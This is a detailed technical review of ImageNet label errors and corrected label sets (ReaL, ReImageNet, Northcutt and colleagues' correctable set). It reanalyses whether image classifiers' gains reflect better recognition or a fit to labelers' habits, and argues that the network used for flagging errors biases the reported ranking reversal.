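The 650 images on which the workers' main label differs from the original label are a more direct test of prominence. A model that gave the workers' answer would match almost none of the original labels on these images, yet the networks matched far more than a random choice among the objects would. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the networks rely on features that people do not consider salient. Uniforms often appear in pictures labeled "pickelhaube" (the spiked helmet), but the helmets rarely appear in pictures labeled "military uniform", so a visible helmet indicates that the label is "pickelhaube".

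Worker mistakes may account for some of the 650 images. The workers were not experts, and the team counted the label they chose, not just the object they meant. If a picture shows a terrier with a ball and most workers choose the wrong breed of terrier, their main label differs from the original even though both refer to the dog. A network that names the right breed has then recognized the dog better than the workers did. Beyer and colleagues excluded fine-grained animal classes to avoid this problem, but the 650 images can include them. Such mistakes may inflate the count, but they cannot explain the helmets, and other classes of objects show the same pattern.

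### Large and dominant objects in ReImageNet

ReImageNet's boxes can be used to check whether models simply predict the class of the largest object. On the 16,666 images with several valid classes, Noisy Student's network, EfficientNet-L2, predicts the largest object's class 58% of the time (about 9,700 images). It matches the original label on at least 12,970 of the images, as a calculation below shows. So on at least 3,250 images, it predicts the original label even though the largest object belongs to another class.

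Size is a poor guide to prominence, however. Volkov and colleagues' examples include a doormat that fills most of its picture but isn't what a viewer notices first, and a small hockey puck that draws attention at once. Their annotators therefore used judgment to mark some objects as dominant. In 323 images with several valid classes, all the dominant objects belong to the same class. GPT-5.4, a general multimodal model, named that class in 79.6% of these images, and EfficientNet-L2 did so in 73.4%. Across all images with several valid classes, EfficientNet-L2 did better, naming a valid class 90.1% of the time, compared with 77.2% for GPT-5.4.

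A network that has learned to prefer the original label to the dominant object would produce this pattern, but the evidence is thin. The six-point difference amounts to 20 images, and the team began adding some of its object marks partway through the work and is still adding them. Qwen3-VL, another multimodal model, named the dominant class in only 67.8% of the same images, so how a model was trained does not consistently predict its result.

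### Models that did not train on the original labels

If models beat the oracle mainly because they learned ImageNet's labeling patterns in training, models that never trained on its labels should have a much smaller advantage. ReImageNet allows a rough check because it contains 15,279 images with several valid classes, including the original label. Based on the number of valid classes per image, a random pick would match the original label about 39% of the time.

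The accuracies that Volkov and colleagues report for different groups of images let us calculate the minimum share of images with several valid labels on which each model matches the original one. GPT-5.4 matches the original label on about 34,900 images that show an ImageNet class. At most 23,200 of these matches can be on images where only the original label is valid, because GPT-5.4 answers correctly on that many. At most 2,300 can be on images where the original label is wrong, because it names a valid class on the rest. That leaves at least 9,370 matches among the 15,279 images where the original label is one of several valid ones, or 61.3%. The table gives the same calculation for SigLIP2-g, which learned to match images with text, and EfficientNet-L2, which trained on ImageNet's labels.

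| Model | Names a valid class (r) | Names the original label, minimum | Share of valid answers that match it (s), minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 100% | about 39% | about 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.6% | 61.3% | 76.1% |
| SigLIP2-g | 92.4% | 80.0% | 86.5% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 95.4% | 84.9% | 89.0% |

All three models do far better than a random pick, including the two that Volkov and colleagues do not class as supervised ImageNet models. Most of the lead over the oracle therefore doesn't seem to require training on ImageNet's labels. Prominence may explain part of the lead. Text on the web may explain another part, because search engines find pictures partly through the text around them, and models such as SigLIP2-g learn from similar text. Without seeing an ImageNet label, such a model could learn that people who post a picture of a spiked helmet mention the helmet.

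EfficientNet-L2 has the highest minimum value of s, as one would expect if training on the original labels adds something. But these are lower limits, so the true values could be closer together or further apart. The models also differ in size, design and training data. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against using the oracle to test for learned quirks than it is evidence of how much label training contributes.

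### Where prominence cannot help

When two classes are duplicates, both labels describe the same object, so models can't guess the original label from which object is more prominent. If they still guessed it correctly, they would have to rely on some difference in how ImageNet's creators collected the pictures for the two classes.

Tsipras and colleagues looked at pairs of classes for which workers regularly accepted both labels. Networks did well on some of these pairs, probably because the image searches for the two classes had returned sufficiently different pictures. On other pairs, even the best networks scored below 40% accuracy, and none was much better than chance at telling the two classes apart. Newer networks did little better on these pairs than older ones. The team suspects that the searches mixed pictures of the two classes and that workers could not separate them, since the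 class names were sometimes nearly identical, as with "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit".

Better networks therefore need a visible cue to predict the original label better than chance, and some duplicate names appear to have none. For a pair of true duplicates with no such cue, no strategy beats a random pick on average. The models in Beyer and colleagues' study must therefore have gained on the oracle mainly through objects that appear together and near-synonyms whose pictures differ.

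### Two readings of the same habit

Both studies conclude that models exploit regularities in ImageNet's labels, but they draw different conclusions about progress. Tsipras and colleagues also asked workers to judge the networks' predictions directly. Workers accepted predictions from more accurate networks more often, and the improvement was larger than the rise in matches with the original labels could explain. They also considered a smaller share of these networks' remaining errors plainly wrong. Workers accepted the best networks' predictions almost as often as they accepted the original labels, both as something in the picture and as its main object.

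If newer networks had improved mainly by guessing original labels that people disagree with, workers should not have found their answers so much better. This suggests that much of the progress up to 2020 was real. Some of the improvement could still have come from label guessing, because the original label is often a reasonable answer that workers would also approve. Tsipras and colleagues warn that once workers find a model's answers as good as the original labels, their judgments can no longer distinguish better recognition from a closer fit to ImageNet.

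Beyer and colleagues make the stronger claim that a significant fraction of past progress came from label bias. The oracle is weak support for this claim, since VGG-16 could beat the oracle on some classes and prominence accounts for part of the lead. The 650 images are better evidence that networks favor the original label over what people see as the main object. But networks of very different accuracy may share this tendency, and if older and newer networks share it equally, it cannot explain why the newer ones score higher.

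## Whether gains on the original labels carry over to corrected labels

The unbiased oracle tests one model at a time, so to judge progress, Beyer and colleagues also compared 30 models by scoring each on both the original labels and ReaL. Newer models should gain on both sets of labels if they score higher because they recognize more objects, and should gain less on ReaL if the cause is a closer match to the labelers' choices.

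### Thirty models, two sets of labels

The models range from AlexNet, which matches 56.4% of the original labels, to an ensemble of three leading networks, which matches 89.0%. Beyer and colleagues split them into a weaker and a stronger half by original accuracy and fitted a straight line to each half. Each extra point of original accuracy went with a gain of 0.86 points in ReaL accuracy in the weaker half and 0.51 points in the stronger half, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001).

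Refitting the lines to the scores in their appendix gives somewhat different slopes, depending on which models one includes.

| Models in the fit | Slope, weaker models | Slope, stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| All 30, split 15 and 15 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| The 27 models above 70%, split 13 and 14 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| The 12 weakest above 70% and the 12 strongest | 0.83 | 0.51 |

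The three weakest models affect the slope so much because none of them exceeds 63% on the original labels, while all the others exceed 71%. The slope falls in every version of the analysis, so the choice of models affects only the size of the drop.

The slope also falls gradually. It is 0.87 between MoCo v2 (71.0% on the original labels) and Inception v3 (77.2%), 0.64 between ResNet-152 (78.2%) and NASNet-A Large (82.6%), and 0.52 between NASNet-A Large and Noisy Student (88.4%). The two halves of any curve that bends like this will have different slopes, so the significance test doesn't show that models began to behave differently at some point. The p-value also overstates the certainty, because several of the 30 models are versions of one another and the ensemble combines three of the others.

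The models rank in almost the same order on ReaL as on the original labels, with only two of the 435 possible pairs swapping places. SimCLR leads ResNet-50 by 0.46 points on the original labels and trails it by 0.12 on ReaL, and a ResNeXt-101 overtakes an improved ResNet-50 that had led it by 0.11. Noisy Student's lead over BiT-L shrinks from 0.83 points to 0.01, or about five images. ResNet-18 overtook much more accurate large networks on the images whose labels Northcutt and colleagues' checkers had overturned, but no small network does so on ReaL.

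### Two steps of progress

ResNet-50 divides the history covered by the 30 models into two steps.

| Step | Gain, original labels | Gain, ReaL | Original errors removed | ReaL errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 19.7 points | 20.1 points | 45% | 54% |
| ResNet-50 to Noisy Student | 12.3 points | 7.6 points | 51% | 45% |

The first gain carried over in full, but only about three fifths of the second did. The scores differ because ReaL accepts some valid answers that do not match the original label and rejects answers that match an original label missing from its own list. ResNet-50 scores 6.8 points higher on ReaL than on the original labels, and Noisy Student only 2.2. Noisy Student must therefore give fewer valid answers that differ from the original label than ResNet-50 does, or more answers that match an original label that ReaL rejects, or both. In *The Impact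 of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) drew the related conclusion from 315 models that accuracy on one label per image can exaggerate differences in performance.

The scores also cover different images, because ReaL leaves out the 3,163 images that ended up with no label. This explains little of the gap, because Noisy Student's accuracy on those images would have to be about 81 points higher than ResNet-50's to account for all of it.

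### The ceiling objection

Gains on any test tend to shrink as scores approach 100%, and scores are higher on ReaL than on the original labels. The second step might therefore look weak on ReaL only because fewer errors remained. Measuring each step by the share of remaining errors it removed accounts for this.

Measured by the share of errors removed, gains from the second step still carried over to ReaL less well than gains from the first. The share removed on ReaL was 1.19 times the share removed on the original labels in the first step and 0.87 times in the second, a fall of 27%. Measured in points, the ratio of the two gains fell by 39%, from 1.02 to 0.62. The ceiling therefore accounts for about a third of the weakening if gains are measured as shares of errors removed. It accounts for almost none if gains are measured by the logarithms of the errors, which counts halving the errors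 twice as double halving them once, because that ratio fell by 37%.

Both calculations assume that a perfect classifier would score 100% on ReaL. If ReaL itself contains errors, a perfect classifier would score lower, and models would have less room to improve. For example, if ReaL wrongly rejects the right answer on 7% of its images, the errors that models could still remove fall from 30.1% for AlexNet to 10.1% for ResNet-50 and 2.5% for Noisy Student. The step from AlexNet to ResNet-50 then removes 67% of these errors, the step from ResNet-50 to Noisy Student removes 76%, and the weakening disappears.

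This version of the objection assumes that a perfect classifier would match every original label, which makes the objection look stronger than it is. The original labels also contain errors, and accounting for them restores some of the weakening. Still, the size of the effect depends heavily on how many errors remain in ReaL.

### Errors left in ReaL

ReaL is missing many valid labels. Beyer and colleagues compared their raters' answers with those of the five experts on the reference images. A simple majority vote of the raters accepted only 71.8% of the labels that the experts accepted, and 90.8% of the labels it accepted were right. The statistical method they used instead did better, but it relied on the same answers. If a valid label is missing, a model that predicts it is marked wrong.

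Corrected labels are also weak for fine-grained animal classes. Beyer and colleagues judge ReaL to be about as good as the original labels for these classes, which means it corrected little. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) re-annotated 625 classes but left out most fine-grained wildlife because earlier work had found it hard to label.

*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested ViT-G/14, a large vision transformer, on two sets of corrected labels. The model scored 90.9% on ReaL and 96.9% on Shankar and colleagues' multi-label annotations. If the second figure is closer to the truth, most of the model's answers marked wrong under ReaL are correct.

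Results on ReImageNet suggest the opposite. Noisy Student's network scores 90.5% on it, almost the same as its score on ReaL, although ReImageNet's annotators found several valid classes in more than twice as many images as ReaL's did. ReImageNet also has errors, particularly for species its annotators could not identify confidently. ReaL may therefore have an error floor of 7%, but these comparisons do not establish it.

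### Models that beat the labels they learned from

The original labels score 90.02% on ReaL when treated as a model's answers, so they are acceptable answers for about 42,160 of its 46,837 images. BiT-L scores 90.54% and Noisy Student 90.55%, so each gives an acceptable answer on about 245 more images than the original labels.

A model can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on because random errors in those labels, as in the whippet example, rarely change its top answer. The two models' lead over the original labels also limits how closely they can have copied them, because a model that reproduced every original label would score 90.02% on ReaL.

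Beyer and colleagues present a second comparison as confirmation, but it restates the first result. They took the images on which a model and the original label disagree, kept those where only one of the two is correct under ReaL, and counted how often the model was the correct one. Recent models are correct on more than half of these images. But the gap in ReaL accuracy between a model and the original labels comes entirely from such images, so any model that scores above the original labels' 90.02% must be correct on more than half of them.

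The way ReaL was made favors the original labels through the unreviewed images and the sixth vote for animals, but it may also have helped BiT-L. BiT-L was one of the six proposal models, so raters always saw its answers on the images they reviewed. Noisy Student did not have this advantage, which may partly explain why BiT-L nearly matches it on ReaL.

Beyer and colleagues also asked people to judge the remaining errors. They showed raters predictions that were wrong under the original labels or under ReaL, together with the supposedly correct labels and example pictures of those classes. The raters said whether each prediction was a clear mistake, not a mistake or impossible to decide. For both sets of labels, clear mistakes became steadily rarer as models' original accuracy rose. Raters also said many of the predictions were not mistakes, far more often for those that were wrong under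 the original labels than for those that were wrong under ReaL. Seeing the supposedly correct labels may have made raters readier to call a prediction wrong, but this would apply to old and new models alike. The study is good evidence that the stronger models recognize more, even where their ReaL scores rise slowly.

### ReaL scores since 2020

Once models passed about 87% on the original labels, further gains carried over even less to ReaL. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) reported 90.45% on the original labels for ViT-G/14, which has nearly two billion parameters, compared with 88.55% for the earlier ViT-H/14. On ReaL, the two models scored 90.81% and 90.72%. The 1.9-point gain on the original labels shrank to 0.09 points on ReaL, less than the sampling error of about 0.14 points in a single ReaL score. Zhai and colleagues took this as a sign that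 ImageNet classification was close to saturation.

A year later, Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of 14 fine-tuned versions of ViT-G/14 and reached 90.94% on the original labels, then a record. The averaged model scored 91.20% on ReaL, the same as the 2020 ensemble, which had scored only 89.03% on the original labels. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) kept Noisy Student's architecture but used a new training method. Accuracy rose from 88.4% to 90.2% on the original labels and from 90.55% to 91.02% on ReaL, a gain of about 0.26 points on ReaL for each point on the original labels.

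*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reports scores for one family of networks across a wide range of sizes. The researchers froze each network after training it on other large image collections, then trained only a final linear classifier on ImageNet's labels. They also report scores on ObjectNet, a set of difficult photographs that did not come from the searches used to build ImageNet.

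| Network, smallest to largest | Original labels | ReaL | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 80.18% | 86.00% | 46.03% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.20% | 88.79% | 56.01% |
| ViT-L/16 | 86.66% | 90.05% | 63.84% |
| ViT-g/14 | 88.51% | 90.50% | 68.84% |
| ViT-22B | 89.51% | 90.94% | 74.30% |

For each percentage point gained on the original labels, accuracy on the corrected ReaL labels rises by 0.69 points from the first network to the second, 0.51 from the second to the third, and 0.31 from the third to ViT-22B. In that last step, errors fall by 21% on the original labels but only 9% on ReaL, while accuracy on ObjectNet rises by more than ten points. The larger networks were still getting much better at recognizing objects when their ReaL accuracy hardly rose, so a flat ReaL score is poor evidence that a gain on the original labels was not real.

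Gains from fine-tuning carry over less well to ObjectNet than gains from larger networks. Fine-tuning all of ViT-G/14 on ImageNet at a higher resolution, instead of training only a final classifier, adds 1.5 points on the original labels, 0.2 on ReaL and 1.0 on ObjectNet. For the larger ViT-e/14, the gains are 1.6, 0.4 and 0.5 points. Fine-tuning may fit the labels more closely, which would explain the difference, but it's hard to be sure because the resolution also changed.

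*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) suggests that improvements at the same original accuracy can carry over to ReaL differently, which a shortage of possible gains on ReaL would not explain. Training ViT-L/16 with the new optimizer Lion instead of the standard AdamW (optimizers are the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training) raised its original accuracy from 87.29% to 88.09% and its ReaL accuracy from 90.11% to 90.62%, a slope of 0.64. Keeping AdamW and moving to ViT-H/14, which has twice as many parameters, raised them to 88.02% and 90.27%, a slope of 0.22. The smaller network trained with Lion scores 0.35 points higher on ReaL than the larger one trained with AdamW, although they match nearly the same share of original labels. This would be expected if size helped a network fit the original labels, but the evidence comes from only one pair of networks.

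### Is the flattening specific to newer models?

Newer models seem to follow the same curve as older ones. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports scores for six recent networks of moderate size, which score between 80.5% and 83.6% on the original labels. The best, a version of DINOv3, scores 83.56% on the original labels and 88.65% on ReaL, while a network from the 2020 list scored 83.25% and 88.33%. Across the six, each additional point on the original labels corresponds to about 0.8 points on ReaL. How well a gain carries over therefore depends more on a model's accuracy than on its date.

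Researchers now often report ReaL as a check on the original score. *DINOv2* (2023) does so because developers of networks that learn from unlabeled images had mostly used validation accuracy "as a debugging signal". *CanViT* (2026) reports that ReaL scores were released for the smaller DINOv3 networks, but original scores were not.

Scoring on corrected labels can change how leading models compare. In *DINOv3* (2025), the largest DINOv3 network trails SigLIP 2 and PEcore, two networks trained on images with text, by 0.7 and 0.9 points on the original labels. On the corrected ReaL labels, all three are within 0.1 points of one another. They are also within 0.2 points on ImageNetV2, a set of new images that other researchers collected and labeled by repeating ImageNet's procedure. A lead that came from fitting the original labelers' habits should have persisted on ImageNetV2, so this one may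 have more to do with the particular validation images.

When two models swap ranks between the original labels and the corrected ReaL labels, the margins are mostly small. In *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023), the compact SoViT-400m/14 trails the larger ViT-g/14 by 0.2 points on the original labels and leads it by 0.1 on ReaL. *DINOv3* reports a larger swap, in which Web-DINO, with 7 billion parameters, leads the much smaller Franca by 1.1 points on the original labels and trails it by 0.6 on ReaL. Franca is probably not the better recognizer, since Web-DINO leads it by 15 points on ObjectNet, even though the swap looks like a large model fitting quirks of the original labels.

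ReaL also seems to disadvantage models that never trained on ImageNet's labels. Djolonga and colleagues tested networks that classify an image by matching it to a class name. One of these, LiT-e/14, scores 85.4% on the original labels and 88.4% on ReaL, while a ResNeXt from the 2020 list with the same original accuracy scores 89.1% on ReaL. If label-trained models gain on the original labels by fitting quirks, one would expect the ResNeXt to score lower than LiT-e/14 on ReaL. The expected pattern does appear on ReImageNet, where SigLIP2-g, a text-matching model, trails EfficientNetV2 by 0.3 points on the original labels but leads it by 0.8 on the new ones. The two re-annotations may disagree because ImageNet-trained networks were used in making ReaL.

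ReImageNet gives a steeper slope among strong models as well. The four models that Volkov and colleagues group as supervised score from 86.5% to 91.3% on the original labels, excluding images that show no ImageNet class. Their slope is about 0.77, compared with roughly 0.25 on ReaL over a similar range. The difference suggests that ReaL's own labels cause much of the flattening at the top, though four models of different designs are limited evidence. Even with ReImageNet's labels, which were made from scratch, gains do not carry over in full. Switching to them adds 1.16 points to EfficientNetV2's score, 0.70 to that of Noisy Student's network and only 0.05 to that of EVA-02, the most accurate of the four.

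## The ranking reversal on mislabeled images

Model rankings barely change on ReaL, but Northcutt and colleagues found that they change sharply on images whose original labels people had overturned. When the corrected labels replace the original ones, ResNet-18 rises from last of 34 networks to first, and the much larger NASNet-Large falls from first to 29th. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that higher-capacity networks reproduce systematic label errors more than smaller ones do. But they used a neural network both to find the images and to propose the corrected labels, so part of the reversal may come from how the images and labels were chosen.

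### How a network picked the images

To find suspicious labels, the team used confident learning, which compares each label with the probabilities a trained network gives for the same image. Networks tend to give higher probabilities to some classes than to others, so the method sets a separate threshold for each class. Each threshold is the average probability the network gives the class on images labeled with it.

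Suppose the network gives "whippet" an average probability of 0.70 on images labeled "whippet", and "greyhound" an average of 0.60 on images labeled "greyhound". The method uses these averages as thresholds. If an image labeled "greyhound" gets 0.75 for "whippet" and 0.15 for "greyhound", the method counts it as a probable whippet, because 0.75 is above the whippet threshold. If another image labeled "greyhound" gets 0.55 for "whippet" and 0.35 for "greyhound", it reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count, even though "whippet" is the network's top answer.

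The method uses these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong. If 36 of 50 images labeled "greyhound" count as greyhounds, 4 count as whippets and 10 don't count as any class, it scales the 40 counted images up to 50 and estimates 5 errors. The estimates for all 1,000 classes add up to 5,440 errors in ImageNet's validation set.

The counts determine only how many images to flag. To decide which ones, the method takes the probability of the original label and subtracts the highest probability given to any other class. For the first greyhound, this is 0.15 − 0.75 = −0.60. The team flagged the 5,440 images with the lowest values.

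Five workers then judged each flagged image. They saw example pictures of the original class and of the network's most probable alternative, and said whether the image showed one, both or neither. For 1,428 images, a majority chose the network's alternative, which became the corrected label. These images form the "correctable set".

The team left out the other 1,488 of the 2,916 confirmed errors, which have no single corrected label, leaving 48,512 test images. The correctable set makes up 2.9% of these, a share that Northcutt and colleagues call the noise prevalence.

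### Thirty-four networks on 1,428 images

The 34 networks come from the software libraries PyTorch and Keras, and all were trained on the original labels. The table shows how 11 of them did on the correctable set. The "neither" column is 100% minus the two published scores, and the next column gives the original label's share of the answers that match either label.

| Network | Library | Original label | Corrected label | Neither | Original, as share of the two | Rank, original to corrected |
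|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PyTorch | 6.5% | 82.4% | 11.1% | 7.3% | 34 to 1 |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 13.5% | 73.7% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 20 to 2 |
| VGG-19, batch-normalized | PyTorch | 13.0% | 73.4% | 13.6% | 15.1% | 23 to 3 |
| ResNet-34 | PyTorch | 13.2% | 72.6% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 21 to 5 |
| ResNet-152 | PyTorch | 15.3% | 70.5% | 14.3% | 17.8% | 5 to 16 |
| VGG-11 | PyTorch | 13.0% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 15.6% | 25 to 17 |
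| Xception | Keras | 17.7% | 68.3% | 14.1% | 20.5% | 2 to 24 |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14.9% | 66.8% | 18.3% | 18.2% | 9 to 28 |
| NASNet-Large | Keras | 19.6% | 66.3% | 14.1% | 22.8% | 1 to 29 |
| SqueezeNet 1.0 | PyTorch | 9.7% | 63.7% | 26.7% | 13.2% | 32 to 32 |
| AlexNet | PyTorch | 11.1% | 59.0% | 30.0% | 15.8% | 31 to 34 |

ResNet-18 gives the corrected label on 1,177 images and NASNet-Large on 947, a difference of 230. NASNet-Large gives the original label on 187 more images than ResNet-18 does, and some other class on 43 more, so repeating the original label accounts for about four fifths of the gap. One would expect this if NASNet-Large had learned the labelers' habits and ResNet-18 had not.

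The reversal doesn't extend to the full test set, where Northcutt and colleagues found that removing or correcting the label errors left the networks' ranking essentially unchanged. The correctable set is too small to change the ranking, since ResNet-18's 16-point lead over NASNet-Large on 2.9% of the images amounts to less than half a point overall. Smaller models such as ResNet-18 outperformed larger ones such as NASNet only on the images with overturned labels, but *Labeling Errors Everywhere*, a newsletter item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that they did so on the corrected test sets.

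"Reversal" also describes ResNet-18 and NASNet-Large better than it describes the whole list. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. The correlation between the two top-1 rankings on the correctable set, calculated from the published ranks, is close to zero and depends on a few networks.

| Networks included | Rank correlation |
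|---|---|
| All 34 | −0.13 |
| Without ResNet-18 | −0.05 |
| Without AlexNet and the two SqueezeNets | −0.45 |
| Without any of these four | −0.40 |

AlexNet and the SqueezeNets rank near the bottom on both sets of labels because they often misidentify the object. Among the other 30 networks, excluding ResNet-18, those that match more original labels tend to match fewer corrected ones, but the tendency is moderate. Close votes among the workers don't seem to cause this tendency, since Northcutt and colleagues report a negative correlation at each of the three levels of agreement they required, although the strictest left only 468 images.

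### One prediction, two labels

Every image in the correctable set has an original label and a different corrected label, and a network's top answer can match at most one of them. If two networks give one of the two labels equally often, the one that matches more original labels must match fewer corrected ones. Most of the 34 networks do give one of the two labels at roughly similar rates, about 79% to 87% of the images for all except ResNet-18, AlexNet and the SqueezeNets. Some negative correlation between original-label and corrected-label matches would therefore appear regardless of why some networks prefer the original label more than others.

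The scores still carry some information, because the networks differ in which of the two labels they prefer. NASNet-Large chooses the original in 22.8% of such cases, three times as often as ResNet-18. But the drop in NASNet-Large's corrected score and the rise in its original score are largely the same observation counted twice, and the change in rank makes the effect look bigger.

Top-5 accuracy avoids this conflict. It counts a label as matched if it is among the network's five most probable classes, so a network can match both labels on the same image. ResNet-18's top five include the original label on 73.8% of the images and the corrected label on 99.6%, so they include both on at least 73.4%. Northcutt and colleagues report that the negative correlation disappears with top-5 accuracy. They suggest that many of these networks were trained with a loss that maximizes top-1 accuracy and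 overfits to noise in it. A simpler explanation is that matching one label no longer prevents a network from matching the other.

NASNet-Large has the corrected label among its top five predictions on 96.6% of the images. When its top prediction is the original label, it usually still ranks the corrected one close behind. These top-5 scores are also evidence against the idea that large networks can no longer identify the correct label.

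Competition between the labels cannot explain all of ResNet-18's success, though, because it also ranks first on corrected labels by top-5 accuracy. It misses 6 of the 1,428 images, while PyTorch's ResNet-50 is second with 22 misses and NASNet-Large is 25th with 49. ResNet-18 ranks 30th by top-5 accuracy on the original labels of the same images. Something makes the corrected labels unusually easy for ResNet-18 to predict.

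### Why the flagging network would always win

The procedure guarantees the flagging network a perfect score on the corrected labels. A network as accurate as ResNet-50 disagrees with about 12,000 of the 50,000 original labels, and the team flagged only the 5,440 images with the strongest disagreement. The flagging network's top answer differs from the original label on every flagged image. The workers saw this answer as the alternative, and it became the corrected label on the correctable set. If the team had scored the flagging network on this set using the same predictions, the network would have matched 0% of the original labels and 100% of the corrected ones.

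This would be true however many labeling habits the network had learned. Suppose a dataset has 100 mislabeled images, and two equally good networks, A and B, each repeat the original label on 15 of them. Their mistakes are independent, so each network's 15 images are a random selection. If researchers use A to find the errors, they miss the 15 images on which A repeats the original label. On the other 85, A repeats none of the original labels, while B still repeats about 15%. If they use B to find the errors, the results are reversed. A would appear not to have learned the labelers' habits in the first experiment, and B would appear not to have learned them in the second, although both had learned them equally well.

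Networks that resemble the flagging network share part of its advantage. A third network that copied A's answers on half of the images and otherwise behaved like B would repeat the original label on only about 7.5% of the flagged errors. ResNet-18 repeats it on 6.5%, less than half the rate of most others. A close resemblance to the flagging network could produce that rate even if the networks had all learned the same things about the labels.

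Human checks don't remove this bias, because workers could reject the network's suggestions but could not add mislabeled images that the network had failed to flag. If the alternative label alone is correct on 3.2% of all 44,560 unflagged images, as in the experts' sample, there are about 1,400 more such errors, roughly as many as in the correctable set.

Northcutt and colleagues expect that including the missed errors would make high-capacity networks look even worse. That would follow if the missed errors resembled the ones they found. But the flagging network did not strongly reject the original labels on the missed images, and it probably predicted some of those wrong labels itself. Where it did, it and any closely related networks would lose points, so including the missed errors could narrow ResNet-18's lead.

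Some corrected labels may also be wrong. On the 934 flagged images that both groups reviewed, experts upheld the original label 548 times and workers 481 times, and workers accepted the alternative label more often than experts did. When workers wrongly accept the alternative, a network that repeats the flagging network's mistake gains a point, and a network that correctly gives the original label loses one. The result for labels on which all five workers agreed reduces this concern, but Northcutt and colleagues note that even unanimous corrections are sometimes wrong.

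A fairer comparison would use mislabeled images that people found without using any of the tested networks. The 2,763 images whose single valid class in ReImageNet differs from the original label come closer to this. A network's top answer still couldn't match both the original label and the ReImageNet one, but no network would get a perfect score just because its own predictions had defined the test.

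### Which network did the flagging?

Northcutt and colleagues say they used ResNet-50's predictions for ImageNet. This is consistent with PyTorch's ResNet-50 ranking second on the corrected labels, despite ranking 20th on the original ones. ResNet-18, which has a similar design, ranks first on the corrected labels.

However, ResNet-18 stands out much more than ResNet-50. It leads ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on corrected labels, while the networks from 2nd to 17th place span only 3.4 points. ResNet-34, the next size up, scores 9.8 points lower than ResNet-18. ResNet-152 is much larger than ResNet-34 but scores only 2.2 points lower. If added capacity caused the decline, one would not expect most of it to occur between the two smallest networks.

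VGG-11 is about as accurate as ResNet-18 on ImageNet as a whole, but it repeats the original label on 13.0% of the correctable set, twice as often as ResNet-18, and its corrected score is 12 points lower. Relatively low overall accuracy is therefore not enough to explain ResNet-18's result.

The pattern would make more sense if the predictions used for flagging came from ResNet-18 or a closely related model. That would explain why ResNet-18 leads by so much, why its top five predictions almost always include the corrected label, and why ResNet-34 does not do as well. It would also mean that the selection procedure largely produced the paper's most striking result.

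There is no direct proof of this. The network used for flagging would give the original label on 0% of the images and the other label on 100%. The released ResNet-18 cannot have supplied exactly those predictions, because it gives the original label on 6.5% of the images and neither label on 11%. The released PyTorch ResNet-50 is even further from 0% and 100%. Different weights or different image cropping could explain either mismatch.

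Additional training could also explain it. Northcutt and colleagues say their best results came from fine-tuning networks on the test images with cross-validation, in which a network predicts only images left out of its own fine-tuning. For ImageNet, they started from a publicly released network. Cleanlab, a company Northcutt and Athalye are affiliated with, has published the resulting probabilities. The accompanying notes, *Cross Validated Predicted Probabilities for each of the ten datasets*, also describe fine-tuning but do not name the ImageNet network. Fine-tuning might have made a ResNet-50 differ from its released version, but it is not obvious why that would make it more like ResNet-18.

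Researchers could test this by taking the most probable label for each of the 50,000 images in Cleanlab's published file and measuring how often each of the 34 released networks predicts the same label. If ResNet-18 matches the file far more often than ResNet-50 does, its first place is probably due to selection. If ResNet-50 matches more often, ResNet-18's result needs another explanation, and the claim about capacity becomes more plausible.

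### Does capacity explain the other scores?

If networks with fewer parameters were more resistant to label errors, SqueezeNet should do especially well. It is the smallest network in the list, with just over a million parameters, but its two versions rank 32nd and 33rd on corrected labels. VGG-19 has about 144 million parameters, twelve times as many as ResNet-18 and more than NASNet-Large, yet its batch-normalized version ranks 3rd. (Batch normalization rescales a network's internal signals to make training easier.)

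This comparison is slightly biased against the capacity hypothesis, because SqueezeNet does badly mainly by often naming a third class. A better measure is the original label's share of the answers that match either label, which excludes those cases. SqueezeNet 1.0 then does better than the batch-normalized VGG-19, at 13.2% compared with 15.1%. But MobileNetV2, with about 3.5 million parameters, is at 17.5%, while AlexNet, with roughly 60 million, is at 15.8%. Parameter count predicts the preference for original labels poorly on this measure as well.

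Comparisons within a family of networks are fairer because the members share a design. Among the ResNets, the preference for original labels rises slightly with size, from 15.4% for ResNet-34 to 16.9% for ResNet-101 and 17.8% for ResNet-152, which is consistent with the capacity hypothesis. In the VGG family, this preference stays between 14.8% and 15.8%, and VGG-19, the deepest network, matches more corrected labels than VGG-11, the shallowest (72.3% compared with 70.4%). Northcutt and colleagues found the opposite order for these two networks on CIFAR-10. The VGG networks differ much more in depth than in parameter count, so which has more capacity depends on how capacity is defined.

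Both libraries distribute several of these networks, so comparing the two copies of each architecture provides another check. If capacity determined the score, the copies should do about equally well. The table shows their accuracy on the corrected labels.

| Architecture | PyTorch | Keras | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.7% | 66.8% | 6.9 points |
| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 66.1% | 5.3 points |
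| VGG-19 | 72.3% | 68.1% | 4.3 points |
| DenseNet-201 | 71.2% | 69.2% | 2.0 points |
| DenseNet-121 | 72.5% | 70.6% | 1.9 points |
| DenseNet-169 | 72.6% | 70.9% | 1.7 points |

PyTorch's copy of ResNet-50 ranks 2nd and the Keras copy ranks 28th, although they have the same design and size. The gap between them is almost as large as the 7.4 points between PyTorch's ResNet-50 and NASNet-Large. Little of the gap between the copies comes from fitting the original labels. The Keras copy repeats the original label only 1.3 points more often, but it names a third class 5.6 points more often.

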